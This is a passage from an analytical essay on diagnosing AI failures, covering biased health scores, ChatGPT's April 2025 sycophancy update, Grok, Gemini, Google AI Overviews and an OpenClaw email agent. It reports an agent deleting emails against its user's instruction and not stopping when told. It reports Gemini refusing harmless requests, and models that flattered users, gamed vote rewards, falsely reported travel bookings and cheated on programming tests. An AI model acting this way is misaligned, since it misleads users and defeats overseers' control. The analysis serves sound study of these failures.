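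*Fairness Without Labels* (2025) objects to the data explanation, arguing that even carefully curated datasets leave problems for groups such as darker-skinned women and that developers also need to change the algorithm. They may need to, but if the curated datasets also contain few of the darkest faces, the remaining gap is weak evidence that better data couldn't close it.

Results on other tasks vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates people's ages, and Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* reports that the leading programs tend to overestimate the ages of East Africans. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that demographic gaps also persist in NIST's tests of face matching. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy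 risks* describes two studies of the English force's system, both published in March 2026. A Cambridge University study found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others. The National Physical Laboratory found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to rule out chance. A demographic group can thus get more or less accurate results than others, and the size of the gap is little help in determining whether the training examples or something else caused it.

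Gender classifiers also have a specification failure, which better datasets would not fix. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites an earlier finding that commercial services did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. Software that can only answer "male" or "female" will misclassify a non-binary person no matter how many non-binary people appear in the training photographs. The makers would have to add another answer, let people correct the result, or stop classifying gender.

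### Changing the label or changing the examples

These cases suggest that the objective was at fault if a new training label fixes the system with the same examples, and that the data was at fault if more representative examples fix it without changing what the label means. Neither the word "bias" nor a database category such as "Distributional Bias" distinguishes the two failures, because both systems treated one group worse than another.

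Mistaking the cause of a failure can waste a great deal of work. Suppose care costs $2,000 a year per chronic condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A Black patient with five conditions then costs $8,000, the same as a white patient with four, and a program that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score. Ten times as many records would only make the $8,000 estimate more certain. Equal numbers of Black and white patients would not help either, because the cost figures for both groups are already right.

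More information could make the ranking worse. A simple program that multiplied each patient's number of conditions by one average price would rank these two patients correctly. If it also had their past spending or their addresses, it may learn to predict the lower cost of the Black patient's care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the health score to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased.

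The opposite mistake is to treat a shortage of examples as a fault in the objective. A developer could penalise errors on darker-skinned women more heavily, which might help a little. But software trained on images of only a few dozen such women can avoid the penalty by memorising their faces, and still fail on new faces.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that developers can run on a small sample to find out which repair they need before paying for it. A simple network learns to compress and reconstruct the records of each group, and the rate at which its errors fall gives an estimate of how many examples that group requires. If the people who share a label differ greatly by race on this measure, the label is suspect. Otherwise, developers can use the estimates to decide whether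 to collect more examples from one group or from both equally.

The test used the records of 1,024 patients from the health-cost case. Among patients at high risk of large total costs, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. Among those at high risk of chronic conditions, there was no clear difference. The result therefore matched the original researchers' choice of chronic conditions as the label, though the test's designers already knew that choice. The test also assumes that a good label selects similar people from each group, which may not be true for every disease.

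For a set of chest X-rays, the method recommended changing the mix of patients but not the labels. The gap in accuracy between Black and white patients shrank by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap shrank by 29% but accuracy fell for both groups, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Gulamali and colleagues had no better set of diagnoses to check the X-ray labels against, so they could not rule out faults in the labels.

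Some systems need both repairs. Using data from a national health survey, the same team reduced a racial gap in predicting deaths by changing the label from death within one year to death within five years and adding more records from Black participants. Making both changes worked better than making either one alone.

### When people's judgments are the labels

The rule is hardest to apply when the labels are themselves biased human judgments, because the labels are then both data and objective, as with Amazon's résumé-screening tool. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings, which racial and gender prejudice can affect. Hanna Wallach, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2018 that systems trained to mimic decisions made in a biased society will reproduce its biases.

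Suppose a company has 1,000 employees in each of two groups, and half of each group do good work. Supervisors give good ratings to 500 people in one group and 300 in the other. Software trained on these ratings will learn rates of 50% and 30%, and adding more employees rated by the same supervisors will not change that. The company could instead ask a panel to rate the same work with the names removed. If the panel gives good ratings to 500 people in each group, retraining on its ratings fixes the problem without adding any employees to the data.

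So we can use the rule to identify the repair, new labels, but not to classify the failure. If the software was supposed to predict good work, this was a data failure, because the supervisors recorded the answers wrongly for 200 people. If it was supposed to predict what supervisors would say, the records were correct and the objective was wrong.

An investigator can try to tell the two failures apart by checking the labels against their own definition. The hospital's cost records were accurate, since the money was spent, so the fault lay in choosing cost as the objective. A doctor's diagnosis, however, can be a wrong record. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that clinicians' judgment can pull diagnoses away from standard criteria. A second doctor could use those criteria to correct the record, which would be a data repair. But there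 are no agreed criteria for rating how good an employee is, or for a user's vote for a chatbot's answer, so an investigator may be unable to say whether such a label is a wrong record or a wrong objective.

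## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' votes on its answers, and withdrew it within days. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so quick to agree with people and praise them that users mocked it. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The case is the clearest documented specification failure in a mass consumer product, because OpenAI has published how it wanted the model to behave and an account of what it rewarded. It is less certain that the votes caused the flattery.

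### Release and withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter account of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

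Some of the flattery was merely silly. When a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other answers could have hurt somebody. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI said the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

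### How the votes entered the reward

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Staff decide how much each signal counts.

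The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Somebody asks whether to put their savings into the cereal café. An accurate answer, advising against it, scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total reward, each answer earns

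(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval score.

The last column of the table shows how often the trained model would flatter, using a standard formula analysed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*kr*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's total reward and *k* is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here *k* is 10, and the untrained model gives each answer half the time.

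| Share of approval, *w* | Accurate answer earns | Flattering answer earns | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 73% |

The ranking reverses once *w* passes 0.3, although the users' votes are the same in every row. Training makes the model less flattering than it was originally when *w* is below 0.3, and more flattering when *w* is above it.

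OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. The table suggests how they could still do harm together. Suppose approval starts with a share of 0.1 and two changes each add 0.12. Either change alone brings the share to 0.22, where the accurate answer still wins, but together they bring it to 0.34, where the flattering answer wins.

On this account, the update was a specification failure because better information would not have helped. A model that correctly predicted the café's bankruptcy would still have received a higher reward for praising the idea. OpenAI had described the behavior it wanted in more detail than makers of consumer products usually do, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but it then rewarded something else. The update was also a case of reward hacking, because the model learned in training to flatter people, which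 nobody had told it to do, as a way to get votes.

### What the tests showed before release

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of questions. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Four employees told the Times that these users preferred its answers to those of other candidate versions and were more likely to come back every day.

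The expert testers were less happy with the new version, known internally as HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said it felt off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, some staff had identified the problem before release but had no test score to weigh against the favourable trial. OpenAI released HH anyway and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

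The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win votes should do well on a test that counts votes, even if its answers are poor.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if OpenAI asks people months later whether the advice was sound, but not if it measures satisfaction by how often people return, because HH would have passed that test too.

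### Other explanations

The people who vote may not be typical users, which would make this a data failure. OpenAI has not said how many people vote or on what kinds of answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. The hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say goodbye. If ChatGPT's votes are similarly skewed, a broader sample might favour accurate answers. But skewed voting may not have been the whole problem, because HH also did well in the trial on return visits, which did not depend on anybody voting.

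People's taste for agreement also varies with who they are and what researchers ask them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, so the overall preference for agreement was weak.

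The collections differed much more when a user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruits people in five countries to study differing values, it lost by 2.3 points. This only partly supports the data explanation, because the two projects differ in their questions as well as their voters. Asking a better mix of people the same question would repair the data, while asking a different question would change the objective.

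Stored memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from a person's earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found such an effect in other tests. Across 14 models, agreement with user claims that called for correction rose by about 7 percentage points when a matching profile of the user was placed just before the question. The April update included changes to memory, but OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts how much they mattered.

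The lack of a flattery test explains why OpenAI released HH, but not why HH flattered people. With such a test, OpenAI might have withheld the model, but it would still have needed to fix it. The case also doesn't fit the usual meaning of an assurance failure very well, because staff noticed the problem within days and could withdraw the model.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) challenges the idea that human preferences are the main source of flattery in chatbots. It tested three models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Copies trained on example answers, but not yet on preferences, already had at least 92% of the flattery score of the copies trained on both. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

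Those models learned from fixed collections of preferences rather than live votes, and the effect of votes depends on how much weight a developer gives them. The finding still suggests that ChatGPT would have flattered people to some extent without any votes, but it doesn't explain why one version flattered them noticeably more than the one before it.

### What OpenAI's evidence can settle

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made ChatGPT more flattering. It can't show what, because OpenAI removed the new vote signal, the memory changes and the fresher data together. To isolate the effect of the votes, OpenAI would need to retrain HH without the vote signal and with everything else unchanged. Neither of its accounts mentions such a run, and it called its explanation an "early assessment". The Times reports more definitely that OpenAI's teams found that the cause was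 giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but it doesn't describe how they established this. Outsiders can't check by rerunning the training, because OpenAI has not published the votes, the weights or a flattery score for HH.

The new signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's flattery, because some of it predates the April update. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG, the version that OpenAI restored in April, dated from late March, and Altman included it among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback may have influenced GG too. OpenAI's first account describes such feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, and its second says that the April update introduced an *additional* signal based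 on it.

OpenAI had some reason to understate the role of its own reward, which makes its admission more credible. However, blaming users' votes is also more comfortable for a company than blaming its decision to let popularity outweigh its experts. The evidence about the cause is weaker than for the health score, where researchers changed only the label. This is still the clearest case of its kind in a mass consumer product because OpenAI identified the part of the objective that it believed was wrong, but outsiders have to take that diagnosis largely on trust.

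### Experiments on training for approval

The closest public substitute for the missing experiment comes from Meta. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight the reward gave to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

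| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. It came from the chatbot becoming more cheerful and more likely to end conversations. In the data used to train the system to predict hearts, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye.

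Little else differed between the versions, so this is strong evidence that giving more weight to approval can change a chatbot's personality and make it less helpful. But Meta did not report whether the chatbot agreed with more false claims, which was the more serious complaint about ChatGPT.

Worse behaviour emerged in a simulation published five months before the ChatGPT update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on votes from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, the travel booking software always failed, and the model learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. In another, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged their habits, while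 giving everyone else suitable advice.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the false booking claims, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead. Existing flattery tests often showed no change after the harmful training, so a company relying on them could miss the problem. Language models played the users, so the simulation shows what training on votes can produce, but not how often real votes would produce it.

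Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward systems trained on human preferences favour flattery. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with a wrong answer suggested by the user and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large pools increased agreement with the wrong answer on those questions and reduced it on the others. As in the café example, whether stronger training helps or harms depends on which answer scores higher.

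### What changed, and whether flattery returned

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release over a model's personality, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give expert testers more influence, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI then made avoiding flattery part of the training objective. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model, where lower is better. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users, compared with GPT-4o.

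These are large improvements, and the figures from real conversations are more convincing than those from a fixed set of prompts. But if OpenAI used similar scoring to train and test GPT-5, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects, so an outside comparison is useful. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

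Some users disliked the change and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65% to 80%. That month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Return visits had counted in HH's favour in April, so the commercial pressure behind the original mistake remained.

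There is no clear public evidence that ChatGPT has had another episode like the one in April 2025, but later figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its answers in simulated conversations testing emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered these results comparable. In the self-harm conversations, compliance fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI acknowledged that this decline was significant, but saw no increase in bad answers in live trials.

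Flattery persists in other models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the finished versions of the three open models sided with the user's stated opinion more than 90% of the time. When users disputed a correct answer, the models abandoned it 43% to 68% of the time. These are small models, and results depend heavily on the test. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), for example, found low average sycophancy across 8,830 results from Google's Gemini models.

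### Wrong instructions: Gemini and Grok

Two other chatbot failures also came from wrong objectives, but neither involved gaming. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War when users asked for historical images. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people that August, using a newer image model.

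On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI blamed outdated instructions in an update that had been live for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which was sometimes extremist. xAI removed the responsible lines, which it said it had found by experimenting with the instructions.

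The Gemini and Grok incidents were both specification failures, because the makers had asked for the wrong thing. Gemini showed a range of people, as Google had tuned it to do, and Grok matched the tone of hateful posts, as its instructions required. Neither model had found an unexpected way to earn a high score. A careful reader of Grok's instructions could have predicted trouble, but rewarding answers that users like sounds reasonable until the results of training show which answers those are.

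The repairs differ for the same reason. xAI could delete a few lines of Grok's instructions without retraining the model. OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing ChatGPT's instructions on that Sunday night in April, but it still had to replace the model because training had made it flattering.

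## Google's search answers and an email agent: failures in the text a model was given

A language model works from what it learned in training and from the text it receives with each request. That text can include the user's question, the maker's standing instructions, web pages and the conversation so far. xAI put bad instructions into this text for Grok, but the text can also be faulty when every instruction is sound. In May 2024, Google's search engine gave its model web pages that contained jokes, and the model repeated the jokes as advice. In February 2026, an email agent deleted messages without asking first, apparently because its software had dropped the user's instruction to wait.

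### Glue on pizza and a rock a day

AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Google announced in May 2024 that everyone in the United States would get them, and about a week later users were sharing screenshots of strange answers. One recommended adding glue to pizza, and another eating a rock a day. Quartz attributed the advice to Reddit forums and satirical news sites.

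According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post of 30 May, the system searches the web before it writes, rather than relying on its training alone, and Google built it to show only information that top results support. Hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and few serious pages discuss it, a gap Google calls a "data void". One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and the summary linked to it. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

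Google also said that people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots. According to Quartz, one viral screenshot showed the system suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google did not mention that screenshot, but said the dangerous answers about depression had never appeared. The company had an obvious interest in denying the worst examples. Repeating the search, as Google advised, was a weak check because the summaries can change between searches and Google was already altering the system. The answers about rocks and glue are safer to analyse because Google admitted to them.

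### Poor pages, poor training or a missed joke

Poor training data could explain the rocks answer, but this is less likely because the summary closely followed one particular page. If the model had learned from jokes on the web that people should eat rocks, it would give that advice without any page to copy. Google could check by asking the model the same question without the search results.

The fault could also lie in the source material available when the system answers, because a search may find nothing reliable to summarise. Adding a few serious pages about why people shouldn't eat rocks would probably change the answer without any retraining.

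Or the model may have misread the tone of the satirical article, which was harmless to anyone who recognised it as a joke. Google could test this by keeping the page and adding a line that identifies it as satire. If the model then stopped recommending rocks, the mistake was a perception failure, because passing on the advice would have been reasonable if the writer had meant it.

The rocks answer probably required both the data void and the missed joke, so fixing either one would have prevented it. The missed joke might itself be a data failure, if the model's training data included too little satire labelled as satire, but only Google could check that.

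There is also some case for calling the rocks answer a specification failure. A top search result supported the answer, and that support is a proxy for truth. If the system judged answers only by this proxy, recognising the satire would have made no difference. Google says it also designed the system for accuracy, and by that standard an answer the system recognised as a joke should score badly. Perception failure therefore fits better, though Google doesn't explain in its post how the system weighs accuracy against support from its sources.

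Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, made a similar mistake in December 2021. When a 10-year-old girl asked it for a challenge, it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*. MyJoyOnline, which carried the same report, says Alexa had "found on the web" this challenge. The diagnosis depends on whether the web page recommended the trick, which would make it poor source material, or warned parents about it, which would mean the source was good and Alexa left out the warning. Amazon said it fixed the error as soon as it learned of it, but such a quick fix may have blocked only that one answer.

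### Google's changes and a later test

Google said it had made more than a dozen broad changes rather than fixing queries one at a time. The system got better at detecting nonsensical questions that should not have a summary. Google limited the use of satire and of potentially misleading user-written material, such as forum posts. It also restricted summaries for types of questions where they had not helped, and tightened the limits on health topics. Most of these changes keep doubtful text away from the model and do not require it to interpret text any better.

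Bad answers may also have become rarer because Google showed fewer summaries. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by BrightEdge, a marketing company, that the share of searches with a summary had fallen from 84% to 15%. A drop of that size would cut the number of bad answers by about 82% even if the system were no more accurate. Google disputed the figures and said BrightEdge had probably looked at a narrow set of queries.

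The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports a more recent test. At the Times's request, Oumi, an AI start-up, ran 4,326 factual questions from a public benchmark through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded the model. Among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

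Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi also used AI models to grade the answers, and checked their judgments by hand only on small samples. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether the system still repeats jokes, because the benchmark consists of factual questions with known answers. The individual mistakes are more useful for telling causes apart.

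| Question | What the linked pages contained | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| How many rocks should I eat? (2024) | Satire | Missed joke and few better pages |
| When did Bob Marley's home become a museum? | No date, an inexact date and two conflicting dates | Poor source material |
| When did Yo-Yo Ma enter the Classical Music Hall of Fame? | The organisation's own list, with his name on it | Misreading of a good page |

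Data voids also remain a problem. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a page about a fictional hot-dog-eating championship in which he beat other technology journalists. A day later, Google's answer listed him first and cited the fictional victory. Google said that most examples of this kind come from unrealistic searches.

Oumi could not be sure what text Google's model had received, so it assumed that the model worked from the linked passages and the titles and addresses of their pages. A claim that those passages don't support may have come from another page or from the model's training, or it may have no source. An investigator needs the actual text to tell these possibilities apart, and that text should exist for the email agent.

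### The agent that cleared an inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendars and other accounts. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she told it to check her real inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it started clearing out messages.

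Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. She then ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes. The agent mentioned hundreds of emails in a later message, though some reports claimed that she had lost her entire inbox.

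Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result.

Her explanation is plausible. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), documentation from around that time, describes the same process. Her explanation would also account for why the problem did not appear during weeks of successful use, since a small inbox may never have filled the context window. In that respect this was a robustness failure, because the real inbox triggered a step that her tests had not covered.

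Losing the order to wait doesn't fully explain why an agent that was supposed to make suggestions began deleting emails. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed something.

If Yue is right about the lost instruction, the main failure was in perception. The agent's text no longer matched what she had asked for, and deleting old mail would have been reasonable if she had requested it. One could also call this a specification failure, because the summary had in effect become the agent's objective and it allowed deletion. However, Yue's instruction only needed to stay in the text, whereas xAI needed to write a better one for Grok.

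### Why it looked like disobedience

Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Many people took it as a story about a machine defying its owner. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* compared the agent to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The AI-generated text in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the agent as "ignoring a critical safety rule". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on one news report, instead records Yue's account that the agent lost the instruction.

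The agent's commands included lines such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Programmers put notes like this in code to explain what it does, and Willison describes these as appearing inside the commands. In the screenshots they look like signs of disobedience, and Futurism presented them as replies to Yue, with the agent "blowing her off". This gave the agent a human motive, as retellings of AI failures often do.

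Compaction does not easily explain why Yue's messages didn't stop the agent. OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact when it compacts a conversation, and she sent these during the deletions. They may have waited in a queue while the agent was working, or the model may have received them and kept deleting. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. None of the messages Willison describes was just that word. Whatever the reason, Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so there was also an assurance failure.

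### Inspecting the text and restoring the instruction

Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, responded to the incident by calling for an end-to-end audit of how such agents go wrong, according to Ahmed. Much of the evidence for such an audit should be on Yue's computer. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Compaction*, says that the full conversation stays on disk and that compaction changes only what the model receives on its next turn. The version from around the time of the incident also describes storing the summary in the session history.

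An investigator could therefore reconstruct the text the model had just before the first deletion and look for Yue's instruction, in her words or in a paraphrase. They could then put the instruction back, change nothing else, and rerun the agent on a copy of the inbox from that point. They should repeat this many times, because the same model can act differently from one run to the next.

| Was the instruction in the text? | Result after restoring it | Diagnosis |
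|---|---|---|
| No | Deletions stop | Lost instruction |
| No | Deletions continue | Lost instruction, but the agent would have ignored it anyway |
| Yes | No restoration needed | Ignored or misunderstood instruction |

Nobody appears to have published such a check of Yue's session, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one on an imitation of it in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They filled a test inbox with 460 emails and asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions but not act until told. The software compacted the conversation into a summary once it exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, using neutral prompts such as "Keep going."

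The agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. When the researchers restated the rule and kept everything else the same, the agent deleted emails in only 13 of 100.

The rule remained after compaction in 25 of the 100 continuations. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule.

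The lost instruction explains more than half of the deletions in this experiment. In the remaining 13 cases, the agent had the rule but broke it. One agent called the delete tool while asking for confirmation, and eventually removed eight emails. Restating the rule may also be less effective than never losing it, because the rest of the summary can still misdescribe the task. One summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

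*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested compliance with workplace rules, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. When the summary of a compacted conversation omitted the rule, a model called GLM-5.1 broke it in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never broke it. The model also obeyed the rule throughout a long conversation without compaction, so length alone did not cause the violations.

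Chen also had models continue from one another's summaries, with 15 runs for each pairing. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries, but in 53% when it continued from a DeepSeek model's summaries. This suggests that developers should focus on fixing the summariser.

A missing rule isn't always the cause of a violation, though. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave more advanced models programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first compaction summary dropped about one of the three rules on average. But the models that cheated had started before that summary was written, so the loss of a rule could not have prompted them. An investigator who looked only at the final text might find that the broken rule was missing and wrongly conclude that its absence caused the violation. The cheating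 may even have caused the loss, since a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

Instructions like Yue's seem especially easy to lose. In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped about 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, but only 6% of requests for features. An agent can often work out a feature request from the files it has already written, while an order to wait for approval may exist only in the conversation.

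### What the agent's apology is worth

After shutting the agent down, Yue asked whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Gizmodo took this as an admission that the agent had known the rule all along.

But Yue had restated the rule in her question and added that the agent deleted her emails without approval. The model therefore had both facts when it replied, and it could easily have produced the same apology whether it had lost the rule by the time it deleted the emails or had ignored it.

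Suppose an investigator considers a lost instruction and an ignored one equally likely. An agent that ignored the rule would confess to Yue's question 90% of the time, and one that lost it would do so 80% of the time. These numbers are invented. The probability that the agent ignored the rule, given its confession, is then

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The apology has moved the probability from 50% to 53%, which is hardly any evidence at all.

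It would have been better to ask the agent what instructions it had when it started deleting, without mentioning the rule. Even then, the model would compose its answer from the text available at that moment, and could give a plausible but wrong account. When METR questioned models that had cheated on its tests, their answers were much better evidence of whether they could recognise cheating as unwanted than of why they had cheated.

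### Keeping the rule in the text

The agent also told Yue that it had written her rule into its memory and that "It won't happen again". She could check the first claim by opening the memory file, and Tom's Hardware notes that the file's contents effectively survive compaction. The promise is less reliable, since Wang and colleagues' agent sometimes deleted emails even after they restated the rule.

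By November 2026, OpenClaw reminded agents to save important notes before compaction. For long conversations, it reserved part of the summariser's input for the user's older messages. By default, new installations also checked each summary for pending requests. The documentation warns that if these checks fail, the software uses the best summary it has and may lose older details.

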